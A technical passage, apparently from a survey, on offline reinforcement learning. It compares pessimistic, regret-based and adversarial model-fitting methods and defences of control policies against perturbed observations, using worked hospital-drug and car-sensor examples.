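where the average is over logged states and actions, and $f(s,\pi)$ is the estimated value of acting as $\pi$ would in state $s$. The critic chooses $f$ to minimize $L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared violation of the Bellman equation on the logged data. The learner then picks the policy with the highest $L$, taking the critic's response into account. A small $\beta$ lets the critic depart further from the data and makes the method more pessimistic.

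With unlimited data, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every $\beta\ge0$, provided that the critic's class of functions contains the true Q-functions and the learner's class of policies contains the behaviour policy. The critic could choose the true Q-function of $\pi$, which satisfies the Bellman equation exactly and whose $L$ is the true gain of $\pi$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$. It will choose another function only if that lowers the total, so the score never exceeds this amount. For the behaviour policy, the two terms in $L$ cancel on average whatever the critic chooses, so its score is always zero. The learner can therefore always find a policy with a score of at least zero, and the true gain of that policy can't be negative.

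The mild patients in the hospital example show what $\beta$ does. The doctors gave 20% of them B, which cures 90%, and the rest A, which cures 80%. If we treat this as a one-step problem and ignore sampling error, the learner gives B to a share $0.2+0.016\beta$ of them, capped at 1. With $\beta=0$ it copies the doctors and 82% recover. With $\beta=10$ it gives B to 36% and 83.6% recover, and with $\beta=50$ it gives B to everyone and 90% recover. A poorly chosen $\beta$ can make the improvement small, but it can't make the learner's policy worse than the doctors'.

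Ordinary pessimism lacks this protection because its critic lowers the policy's own value instead of the difference. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the critic can give every policy the lowest possible value, and the objective then doesn't favour the behaviour policy over a worse one. But if the critic must satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on unlimited data, the two methods rank policies identically, because the log then determines the behaviour policy's value and subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. The relative method's advantage therefore comes from how it handles a critic that fits the data imperfectly.

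The guarantee is only approximate with finite data, but Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. In one simulated control task, their method beat the behaviour policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range. This is useful because such settings are hard to choose without trying out the policy.

### When the baseline is poor

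Critics object that a guarantee relative to a bad baseline is worth little. If D were the policy in use, A, B and C would all pass the test. Defenders reply that passing is only the minimum, since the method then chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed gain. With D as the baseline, that policy is A, which is worth at least 2 more than D in both worlds.

A harder problem is that the rule can preserve the status quo, whatever it is. With $\Gamma=2.5$, the hospital can't tell from its records which drug is better for either group, so it would keep whichever drug it already uses. A hospital that uses A would avoid a possible loss of up to 12 recoveries per 100 patients, but could give up a gain of as many as 31.

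Jin and colleagues encountered this problem with data on 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme. Their method assigned training to nearly everyone when it made no allowance for hidden confounding, but to almost no one when the baseline was to train no one and $\Gamma$ was 1.5 or more. Their calibration suggested a $\Gamma$ of 2.5.

One remedy is to use a better baseline, and Jin and colleagues also consider letting applicants decide for themselves, as they did in the log. The log records the average result of that policy directly, so it is known even with hidden confounding. Maximizing worst-case value is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case gain over current practice. With $\Gamma=1.5$, the resulting policy left the decision to 98.5% of applicants. This mostly keeps the status quo, but that is more sensible than closing the programme.

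Another remedy is to collect new data. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with $\beta=0$ and raising it gradually while the policy is in use. Each step should do no worse than the behaviour policy, apart from errors due to limited data. Each step also produces records of actions that the old log rarely contained. A hospital could instead run a small randomized trial of A and B.

If new data are unavailable, the case for the rule depends on whether evidence outside the log supports the baseline. If the baseline treatment has already passed a randomized trial, a doctor has good reason to demand strong proof before abandoning it. But if A is merely the drug the hospital adopted first, the rule favors it without evidence. A hospital choosing between "always A" and "always B" by worst-case regret would switch to B, because the most it could lose by switching is less than the most it could lose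 by staying with A.

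## The case for guarding prediction error on actions the data rarely show

Worst-case value, regret and gain all score policies. Some researchers would start earlier, with the model that predicts what each action will do. If an analyst fits such a model to the log and then uses it to search for a policy that performs well, the result depends on the model's predictions for actions the log may rarely contain.

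Mild patients on drug B make up a tenth of the hospital's records. Suppose a model predicts a recovery rate of 0.6 for them when the true rate is 0.9, and gets every other rate right. Excluding the randomness of individual recoveries, its mean squared error on the records is only 0.009. But half the patients treated under "always B" would be mild, so the error under that policy is 0.045. The policy's estimated value is then 0.55 instead of 0.70, which makes B appear no better than A.

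### How a behaviour policy can mislead a model

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated ball. At each step, a controller pushes the ball with force $a$, which moves it from position $y$ to $y+a$, plus some noise. To keep the ball near 62.5, the controller uses a force of about $(62.5-y)/15$. In the log, $a$ is therefore larger when $y$ is lower, and the false rule $y'=62.5-14a$ fits nearly as well as the true rule $y'=y+a$.

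When the ball is at 47.5, the controller pushes with force 1 and both rules predict 48.5. If a new policy pushes with force 2 instead, the true rule predicts 49.5 and the false rule predicts 34.5. A neural network trained on this log in the ordinary way learned that stronger pushes send the ball lower.

Chen and colleagues call this *selection bias*. The log records everything that influenced the action, unlike the data in the hormone therapy studies, but the controller almost never tried a different force from the same position. The 2023 conference version of *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* stresses that a model learned from such data can fail even when a policy plans only one step ahead. In that title, "counterfactual" refers to actions the behaviour policy did not take, whereas ACoE concerns observations that an attacker has altered.

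### Training against the least favourable policy

If the analyst knew which policy would use the model, importance weighting could adapt the fit to that policy. In practice the model has to serve many candidates, so Chen and colleagues train it against the worst of them. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$, let $d^{0}(s,a)$ be the frequency in the log, and let $\ell_M$ be the loss of model $M$ on a logged transition. The objective is

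$$\min_M\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{0}(s,a)}\,\ell_M(s,a,s')\right].$$

For a single decision, the ratio is the familiar importance weight $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$.

The inner maximum is the hard part, because nobody can run the candidate policies in the real environment to see how often they reach each state-action pair. An adversary free to choose any frequencies would put all its weight on the pair with the largest loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared frequencies. With a penalty of the right size, the ideal adversary weights each pair in proportion to the model's expected loss there. Three pairs with losses of 1, 2 and 7 would get weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

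The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the observed next state. Its expected value is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's prediction from the truth, plus the entropy of the true transition, which measures how random the environment is.

To estimate the divergence, the GALILEO algorithm runs an imitation of the behaviour policy inside the model. One classifier learns to distinguish the resulting transitions from logged ones. A second does the same using only the state and action, so comparing the two isolates errors in the next state. The model then learns to generate transitions that are hard to distinguish from logged ones. It also fits the logged transitions, with extra weight where its own were easy to distinguish.

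This approximation departs from the original aim in two ways. First, the entropy term puts more weight on noisy transitions, although no model can reduce that part of the loss. DRO has the same weakness in Agarwal and Zhang's example of the quiet and noisy worlds. Second, the derivation divides by $d^{0}(s,a)$, which would give rare pairs more weight, but the algorithm omits this factor so that it can use the logged data unchanged. A rare action therefore gains weight if the model predicts it badly, but not because it is rare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the omission adds bias in theory, but report no significant harm in their experiments.

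### Tests in simulation and on a delivery platform

In a control problem similar to the ball problem, Chen and colleagues varied how much the behaviour policy explored by adding, with probability $p$, a random amount between $-e$ and $e$ to its action. The table shows the prediction error over the whole range of actions.

| Method | $e=1$, $p=1$ | $e=0.05$, $p=1$ | $e=0.05$, $p=0.2$ | $e=0.05$, $p=0.05$ |
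|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting | 5.15 | 23.64 | 33.52 | 37.50 |
| Importance weighting for a uniform policy | 5.22 | 5.02 | 20.23 | 31.95 |
| GALILEO | 5.17 | 4.70 | 4.87 | 6.17 |

The three methods were equally accurate when the behaviour policy experimented widely. When it hardly experimented, only GALILEO still predicted the responses well.

GALILEO also had the lowest error on eight of nine simulated treatment problems based on cancer patients' data, but that measure combines the errors for all actions. Chen and colleagues also measured the largest error for any action, which is closer to what GALILEO is meant to reduce. On that measure, another method did better on at least four of the nine problems.

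In tests on three simulated robots, models were trained on logs from mediocre policies and tested on data from experts. GALILEO's error on the expert data was 17% to 31% lower than that of ordinary fitting, but still three to nine times its error on the training data. Policies trained entirely inside any of the learned models failed over the usual 1,000 steps. Over 10 to 40 steps, GALILEO's policies scored 51 on average, where 100 is the score of a policy trained in the real simulator. Ordinary fitting scored 21, and weighting for a uniform policy scored 20. SCIGAN, an earlier adversarial method, scored 42, so much of the improvement came from adversarial training in general.

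The last test used a food-delivery platform, where human experts raised couriers' allowances when few couriers were available. In almost all of the six cities, models fitted to the log in the ordinary way predicted that higher allowances reduce the supply of couriers. A policy based on such a model would have cancelled the allowances. GALILEO predicted the correct direction of the effect in every city.

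In a 14-day trial, a policy based on GALILEO raised the share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points, depending on the city. The control group kept the experts' policy, so the trial measured the whole system's improvement over current practice, not how much the reweighting contributed.

### Reward models for single decisions

The same idea applies to a hospital that makes one decision per patient. Analysts often fit a reward model and use importance weighting to correct its remaining errors. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, they would ideally fit the model with the weights $\pi/\pi_0$. Agarwal and Zhang note that this improves results considerably. They add that analysts usually simplify or skip it when searching for a policy, because each candidate needs different weights.

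Their minimax regret method can handle all the candidates at once by treating each policy's weights as a separate world. It chooses the reward model $\eta$ that minimizes

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[L_\pi(\eta)-\min_{\eta'}L_\pi(\eta')\Big],\qquad L_\pi(\eta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(\eta(x_i,a_i)-r_i\big)^2 .$$

The regret in this formula is the reward model's shortfall in prediction, which is different from a policy's shortfall in value.

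Suppose the hospital will give every patient the same drug and wants a simple model that predicts recovery from the drug alone. The model is misspecified because severity also matters. Ordinary fitting gives 0.70 for A and 0.58 for B, the same as the unfair count, so the hospital chooses A. With the weights for "always A", the best estimate for A is 0.55, and with the weights for "always B", the best estimate for B is 0.70. A model with these two estimates has zero regret under both policies, so the minimax method selects it and the hospital chooses B, the better drug.

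Without the subtraction, the method could fail. Because individual recoveries are random, the lowest possible loss is 0.2475 under "always A" and 0.21 under "always B". The worst-case loss is smallest when the estimate for A is 0.55 and the estimate for B is anywhere between 0.51 and 0.89. An algorithm that minimizes raw loss could therefore estimate 0.52 for B and choose A.

Adding severity to the model would also solve the problem. With enough records, ordinary fitting would then recover all four rates, and reweighting would change nothing. The case for reweighting is therefore strongest when the model is too simple or when, as in the ball example, the log has too few informative records for the learner to find the right rule.

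### Unknown weights over many steps

Even for one known policy, the weights are hard to find over many steps because they depend on which states the policy would reach. *Marginalized importance sampling* therefore guards against many possible sets of weights. GALILEO's adversary instead varies the policy, because nobody knows which one will use the model.

For a candidate Q-function $f$, the *Bellman error* of a state-action pair is $f(s,a)$ minus the expected value of $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, where $f(s',\pi)$ averages over the actions $\pi$ would take next. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the estimated value of $\pi$ exactly equals the average Bellman error over the pairs that $\pi$ visits, divided by $1-\gamma$, and the method starts from this formula.

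Positive and negative errors that cancel in the log may not cancel under the policy. Suppose the Bellman error is 0.2 for one state-action pair and −0.2 for another, and both are equally common in the log, so the average error there is zero. If the policy visits the first pair 90% of the time and the second 10%, the average error under the policy is 0.16, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the estimate of the policy's value is 1.6 too high.

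The analyst therefore specifies a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate Q-functions and a class $\mathcal{W}$ of weight functions, and picks the $f$ that minimizes

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\left|\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\right|.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting estimate of the policy's value has an error of at most a constant times

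$$\frac{w_{\max}V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in $\mathcal{W}$, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $N$ is the number of candidate Q-functions times the number of weight functions.

This guarantee assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the policy's true Q-function and that $\mathcal{W}$ contains the true ratio $d^\pi/d^0$. The true Q-function has zero Bellman error everywhere, so its reweighted error is zero under any weights, and enlarging $\mathcal{W}$ never rules it out. Because $\mathcal{W}$ contains the true ratio, the worst reweighted error is at least as large as the error in the policy's value, so a small worst case guarantees an accurate estimate. The bound on the weights serves as the coverage condition, since a bounded class cannot contain an infinite ratio.

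It is enough for $\mathcal{W}$ to contain weights that give the same average Bellman error as the true ones. If it contains no such weights, the method can still produce a valid lower bound on the policy's value, but the bound may be loose. Some extra assumption is unavoidable, because good coverage and a class containing the true Q-function are not enough for accurate evaluation. Jiang and Xie cite a 2021 proof of this by Foster and colleagues. Methods that square the Bellman error instead assume that the Bellman update of every function in $\mathcal{F}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, or to a second class that the analyst supplies.

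In their 2025 survey, Jiang and Xie say that these min-max problems are hard to optimize when the weights come from a neural network, and that this is one reason the method has not become popular.

### From prediction error to regret

If a model's estimate of each candidate policy's value is off by at most $\epsilon$, the policy with the highest estimate is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one. In the worst case, the model overestimates the chosen policy and underestimates the best one, each by $\epsilon$. For a single decision, a worst-case mean squared error of $\epsilon^2$, excluding noise, is enough to guarantee this bound, so a mean squared error of 0.01 limits regret to 0.2.

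This guarantee becomes much weaker over many steps. Suppose the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of $\epsilon$, averaged over the state-action pairs a policy visits. Jiang and Xie's results imply that the model's estimate of the policy's value can then be wrong by up to $\gamma\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, even $\epsilon=0.001$ allows an error of 9.9 on a scale of 100. Chen and colleagues blame the failures at 1,000 steps on the accumulation of such errors.

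Low prediction error is also more than a good decision requires. A model that overrates every action by 0.2 still picks the right one, and underrating a bad action does no harm. Jiang and Xie give a bound for the policy $\pi_f$ that always takes the action with the highest $f$:

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\pi_f)\le\frac{\bar e(\pi_f)-\bar e(\pi^\star)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. The Bellman error is now $f$ minus its Bellman update, which takes a maximum over next actions, and $\bar e(\pi)$ is the average of that error over the pairs that $\pi$ visits. Regret can be large only if $f$ is too low along the best policy's path or too high along the chosen policy's path.

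The main argument for protecting the predictions for every candidate policy is that nobody knows before fitting the model which policy will be chosen. But this protection requires data that cover every candidate. Pessimism avoids that requirement by deliberately making $f$ too low, so that $\bar e(\pi_f)$ can't be positive and only the error along the best policy's path matters.

### Policies no one would deploy

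Guarding against prediction error for every policy can also make the decision worse. Suppose a drug's true recovery rates are 0.50 with no dose, 0.70 with a single dose and 0.10 with a double dose, which is toxic. In the logged data, 49% of patients received no dose, 49% a single dose and 2% a double dose. The model wrongly assumes that each additional dose changes the recovery rate by the same amount.

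| Rates | No dose | Single dose | Double dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary fit | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Smallest worst-case error, all three doses | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Smallest worst-case error, no dose and single dose only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The worst-case fit over all three doses is valuable if the hospital might give the double dose. With either of the other fits, the hospital would choose the double dose and cure 10% of patients, whereas with this one it would choose no dose and cure 50%. But if doctors know the double dose is toxic and would never give it, guarding against prediction error on that dose does harm. The hospital would then choose the single dose and cure 70% with either of the other fits, but would still choose no dose and cure 50% with the worst-case fit.

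The set of policies to protect should therefore contain only those the hospital might deploy, and the evidence for leaving one out must come from outside the fitted model. Agarwal and Zhang's method makes the set easy to restrict because the analyst supplies it. GALILEO's approximate adversary weights state-action pairs by the model's loss, whether or not any policy under consideration would reach them, so the analyst has no direct way to exclude the double dose.

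## Measuring the loss an attacker causes

Altering what a policy observes can harm it even when the model is accurate. In the hospital with the resistant infection, the policy that chooses by severity loses a quarter of its value when an attacker swaps the severity entries, although every drug still works as the model predicts.

Belaire and colleagues want policies that keep this loss small, and they start from the weaknesses of existing defences. Adversarial training trains a policy on altered observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 version in which the alterations make the policy more likely to choose the worst action. Adversarially trained policies often fail against attackers that were not part of their training. Regularization methods instead train the policy to act alike on similar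 observations, so that fewer attacks change its action. But training can't cover every similar observation, and an attack that does succeed causes as much loss as before. Maximin methods raise the policy's value under the worst attack but often lower its value when nobody attacks.

A policy that avoids the loss itself should stay out of situations where a false observation would do a lot of harm. A self-driving car, for instance, would leave more room around other vehicles so that an error in a measured distance matters less.

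### Why the exact loss is hard to minimize

In their earlier paper, Belaire and colleagues describe an attacker by a rule $\mu$. When the true state is $s$, the policy observes $\mu(s)$, which must lie in the neighbourhood $N(s)$, the set of states that differ from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. The goal is to find the policy with the smallest loss against the most damaging rule:

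$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\mu}\big[V^{\pi}(z_0)-V^{\pi,\mu}(z_0)\big],$$

where $z_0$ is the first observation.

They give three reasons why standard algorithms can't solve this directly. First, there can be infinitely many attackers to search over, and a policy trained against a few types may fail against others. Second, the problem lacks *optimal substructure*, the property that the best plan from today onward contains the best plan from tomorrow onward, which the Bellman equation depends on. Here one observation can correspond to several true states, so the learner can't choose the best action for each state separately. Third, *policy-gradient* methods, which improve a policy in small steps by estimating how each change affects the objective, would have to simulate attacked sequences. The number of these grows exponentially with their length. With five possible observations at each of 20 steps,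 there are about 95 trillion ways to attack a single sequence of states.

### A penalty from the worst nearby state

CCER, short for cumulative contradictory expected regret, gets around these problems by leaving the attacker out of the formula:

$$C^{\pi}(z)=r(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in N(z)}r(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[C^{\pi}(z')\big].$$

The first two terms compare the reward of the policy's action in the observed state with that of the same action in the worst nearby state. CCER adds this gap at every step, whether or not anyone attacks. The next state $z'$ follows from $z$ as if the observation had been correct. The formula has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the reward gap in place of the reward, so the problem again has optimal substructure.

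Belaire and colleagues build three algorithms on CCER. The value-based one, RAD-DRN, trains a neural network to predict each action's CCER, then takes the action with the lowest prediction. To account for reward again, the policy trains for another 500 episodes to maximize value minus $\beta$ times CCER, choosing only between the highest-value action and the lowest-CCER action.

RAD-PPO adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. RAD-PPO makes an action more likely if the action leads to less CCER than the policy's average.

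RAD-CHT reintroduces attackers, using a theory of human behaviour in games in which each player assumes that the others reason less deeply. At level 0, both the policy and the attacker act at random. At each later level, the policy minimizes its loss against a mixture of the lower-level attackers, while the attacker does as much damage as it can to a mixture of the lower-level policies. At level 3, for example, the mixture gives weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to levels 0, 1 and 2. The computer must hold the models for all levels in memory at once, and the hardware did not have enough memory to do this for Atari games.

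In practice, the learner can't check every nearby state to find the lowest reward. Belaire and colleagues sample ten states and report that this was enough in their tests. But if only 1% of the neighbourhood is dangerous, ten random samples will miss the danger about 90% of the time.

CCER also differs from the loss it replaces. The difference is easy to see in the hospital example because each patient needs only one decision. An attacker can show either severity entry, and half of the patients have mild cases.

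| Policy | Value without attack | Loss when the attacker swaps entries | CCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for mild, A for severe | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Always A | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

"Always B" loses nothing to the attack, yet its CCER is as high as that of the policy that relies on the chart. When the chart reads "mild", B should cure 90% of patients, but it would cure only 10% if the patient were severe, a gap of 0.8. That gap reflects how much worse severe illness is, and a better-informed doctor could not remove all of it. When the chart reads "severe", the worst nearby state is the observed one, so the gap is zero. The average gap is therefore 0.40.

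### Scoring a policy on a belief

The later paper replaces the worst nearby state with a belief $b$ over the true states that could lie behind the observation. If the attacker's rule and the transition model are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact belief. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P_o(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum is the chance of reaching $s'$, and $P_o(o\mid s')$ is the chance that the attacker would then show $o$.

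Cumulative ACoE, or C-ACoE, adds up the difference between the reward in the observed state and the average reward under the belief. With $s_o$ for the observed state and $a$ for the policy's action,

$$\delta(s_o,b)=r(s_o,a)-\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o',b')\big],$$

where the next observation and belief come from the attacked environment.

Unlike CCER's gap, this difference can be negative, which fixes the problem with "always B". An analyst who knows that the attacker swaps every entry can infer that a chart marked "mild" belongs to a severe patient, which gives a difference of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. A chart marked "severe" belongs to a mild patient and gives $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The average is zero, which is the true loss. For the policy that chooses by severity, the differences are 0.8 and −0.5, and their average is again the true loss, 0.15.

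Over many steps the match is only approximate. Belaire and colleagues prove that

$$\big|V(s_o)-U(b)-\delta(s_o,b)\big|\le\frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

$V$ and $U$ are again the policy's values without an attack and under attack, starting from the observed state $s_o$ and the belief $b$. $K$ is the largest value of $V$ over all states. $\Xi$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distribution of the next state if $s_o$ were the true state and the distribution of the next observation given belief $b$ and the attack. The bound must hold for every observation, belief and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

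The proof subtracts the Bellman equation for $U$ from the one for $V$. At each step, this leaves the reward difference, the discounted loss from the next step onward, and the discounted difference between the average of $V$ over ordinary next states and its average over attacked next observations. C-ACoE includes the first two terms but omits the third, which is at most $\gamma K\Xi$. Summing this error over all steps gives the bound.

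At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. Since rewards can't be negative, the loss can't exceed $K$, so the bound is informative only if it is below $K$. That requires $\Xi$ to be under about 0.01, which means the attack must change the probabilities of the next observation by no more than about one percentage point in total. In a simulator with deterministic physics, even slightly different states usually lead to different next states. The two distributions then have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is $99K$.

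Belaire and colleagues recognize that total variation can't distinguish a near miss from a distant one, and they prove a second bound with the Wasserstein distance:

$$\frac{\gamma L(\xi+\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$L$ is the steepest slope of the value function, $\epsilon$ is the attack radius and $\xi$ bounds the distance between the next states when two neighbouring states receive the same action. This version works for deterministic systems, but the factor of 99 remains. With the attack radius of 0.1 used in training, the bound is at least $9.9L$, so it is useful only where value changes slowly from state to state. The surrogate could still be accurate when the bound is loose, since errors at different steps may cancel, but the case for C-ACoE then depends on experiments.

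### Guessing which state is the true one

The attacker's rule and the transition model are unavailable in practice, so Belaire and colleagues replace the exact belief with a guess based on the current observation. Both of their constructions assume that the attacker wants to change the policy's action.

*Adversary-aware belief estimation* (A2B) gives more weight to nearby states in which the policy would have acted differently:

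$$b(s)\;\propto\;\exp\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's distribution over actions in state $s$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

*Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation* (A3B) also considers what else the attacker could have shown. If $\nu(s)$ is the observation that would change the policy's behaviour most when the true state is $s$, then

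$$b(s)\;\propto\;e^{z(s)},\qquad z(s)=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}.$$

The score $z(s)$ is close to 1 if showing $s_o$ is nearly the best attack available from $s$, and close to 0 if the attacker had a much better option, since a competent attacker would have taken it. The algorithm finds $\nu(s)$ by taking 50 small steps in the direction that changes the policy's behaviour most.

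Suppose a car's sensor reports a gap of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 5 metres. For simplicity, assume the true gap is 15, 20 or 25 metres. If it is 15 or 25, the attacker changes the car's behaviour most by making the sensor report 20.

| True gap | Chance that the policy keeps its speed | Reward for keeping speed | Reward for braking | A2B belief | A3B belief |
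|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 20 m (observed) | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 25 m | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

For keeping speed, the CCER of this one step is $0.9-0.2=0.70$. The average reward is 0.39 under the A2B belief, so the C-ACoE is 0.51. Under the A3B belief, the average reward is 0.65 and the C-ACoE is 0.25. For braking, the CCER is 0.10, and the C-ACoE is 0.01 under the A2B belief and 0.04 under the A3B belief.

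If only this step counted, a learner that subtracts a multiple of the penalty from the reward would switch to braking once the multiple exceeded 0.67 with CCER, 0.81 with A2B or 1.9 with A3B. Belaire and colleagues used a multiple of 0.2 in their main experiments, and at that value the car would keep its speed in all three cases.

A3B gives so much weight to the 25-metre gap because it divides by the strength of the best attack. Showing 20 metres instead of 25 barely changes what the car does, but no other reading would change it more, so the score is still 1. The division also keeps every score between 0 and 1, so no state can receive more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. With ten sampled states, the belief in the most suspicious one is at most 23%. If that state is the only dangerous one, a reward gap of 0.70 shrinks to at most 0.16.

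A3B's nearly equal weights may explain why scores on one simulated robot hardly changed when Belaire and colleagues varied the number of sampled neighbours from 2 to 20. With such weights, A3B computes something close to a plain average, and the expected value of a plain average doesn't depend on the sample size. Belaire and colleagues instead credit the exponential weighting, which favours extreme values.

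### An attacker who may not be there

Both constructions of the belief give the observed state the lowest possible weight, because a policy acts the same way there as it does on the observation. When the observation is correct, the true state therefore gets the lowest weight.

The frequency of attacks can change the exact C-ACoE a lot. Suppose the true gap is 15 metres 10% of the time, 20 metres 80% of the time and 25 metres the other 10%. If an attacker always alters the reading, a report of 20 metres means the true gap is equally likely to be 15 or 25 metres, and the exact C-ACoE for keeping speed is 0.30 for this step. If the attacker alters only one reading in ten, the same report means the true gap is 20 metres with a probability of 97%, and the C-ACoE is 0.008. The two guesses, 0.51 and 0.25, don't change with the frequency of attacks.

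One can defend this by treating $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty, as the probability of an attack, since the exact loss can be interpreted that way for $\lambda$ up to 1. The belief then only needs to describe what happens if there is an attack, but it still depends on the attacker's preferences. Someone who wants the car to crash may choose a different reading from someone who wants the largest change in the car's action. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the Kullback-Leibler divergence being a good measure of an attack's strength.

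An alternative is to make no guess about the attacker's preferences. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, represent the belief as a set of states instead of a probability distribution. The set contains every state that could be the true one given the observations and actions so far, and the policy takes the action whose lowest Q-value over the set is highest. They object to averaging over candidate states because it mixes a bad candidate with harmless ones, while the attacker can pick the bad one.

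Earlier readings can shrink the set. If the car's previous reading was 30 metres, the true gap was then at least 25. If the gap can close by at most 5 metres per step, it must now be at least 20, which rules out the 15-metre gap. The lowest immediate reward for keeping speed rises from 0.2 to 0.9. This calculation requires a limit on the attack and a model of how the gap can change. Guaranteeing that the set contains the true state also makes the policy cautious again, as the maximin rule does. Venkatesh and colleagues found that their policy could be overly cautious when there was no attacker, because the set rarely narrowed to one state.

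### Putting the penalty into training

Keeping track of past observations takes a lot of computation, so Belaire and colleagues mostly use policies and beliefs that depend only on the current observation. With that restriction, C-ACoE regains optimal substructure, and ordinary algorithms can minimize it.

Their PPO variant runs the current policy in a simulator and records the rewards. For each step it calculates the *advantage* $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour, and the total C-ACoE from that step onward, $\hat\delta_t$. It then updates the policy with

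$$A_{c,t}=\hat A_t-\lambda\hat\delta_t$$

in place of the ordinary advantage. With $\lambda=0.2$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 and a later C-ACoE of 3 scores −0.1. The update makes that action less likely, whereas ordinary PPO would make it more likely. Two further networks learn to predict the value and the C-ACoE. A companion algorithm for problems with a short list of actions takes the action with the highest Q-value minus $\lambda$ times its predicted C-ACoE.

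### Rewards that barely vary

Both penalties compare immediate rewards, so they provide little information where nearby states earn the same reward. An attack there can still cause a large loss, because the wrong action can lead to lower rewards later.

A robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a prize worth 1, the other leads to nothing, and a sign shows which is which. Opening either door earns no immediate reward. If the robot follows the sign, its value is $\gamma$ without an attack and 0 when an attacker swaps the sign, so the loss is $\gamma$. CCER and C-ACoE are both zero, however, because swapping the sign doesn't change the immediate reward, and the attacker can't mislead the robot once it is inside a room.

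Adding a button that always delivers a prize worth 0.6 on the next step gives the robot a way to avoid the loss from an attack entirely. But maximizing value minus C-ACoE does not favor pressing it, however large $\lambda$ is, because the whole loss is in the term that C-ACoE omits. Although Belaire and colleagues treat that term as outside the policy's control, the robot controls it here by choosing whether to press the button.

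The problem appears in the experiments in Belaire and colleagues' earlier paper. RAD-DRN struggled in Pong, where a player earns a reward only when someone wins a point. RAD-PPO did well in the same game, which they attribute to the strengths of PPO. But if CCER is nearly uninformative in Pong, a good score there is weak evidence for CCER.

### What a fixed log would have to supply

Both methods learn by trying their current policy in a simulator and observing what follows, rather than from logged data. The earlier method used about three million frames for each Atari game, and the later one used 900 episodes for each simulated robot. Belaire and colleagues note that their estimate of C-ACoE needs samples of the next observation, which "are available from the simulator".

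To calculate the same penalties from a log, an analyst would first need the reward of the policy's action in states near each observed one. The hospital's records contain these rewards because they include both drugs at both severity levels. A walking robot's state may have 17 coordinates, and a log will almost never contain the same action from a neighbouring state, so the analyst would have to fit a reward model and use it where the data are sparse.

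The analyst would also need a model of the next observation under the new policy, including what the attacker would show. CCER doesn't require modeling what the attacker would show, because it assumes no attack at the next state. But RAD-DRN takes a minimum over next actions, and with a fixed log that minimum would tend to select actions whose CCER the network underestimates. Ordinary offline learning has the same problem with overestimated values, and the remedy here would be to raise the estimated CCER of rarely logged actions.

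### Offline defences

Existing offline methods protect a quantity related to the loss rather than the loss itself. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) train a policy on a fixed log to behave similarly on nearby observations. They point out that methods designed for simulators don't transfer directly, because an altered observation may be unlike anything in the log, and value estimates for such observations are unreliable. Simply smoothing the Q-function can spread high values from safe states to dangerous ones just outside the data.

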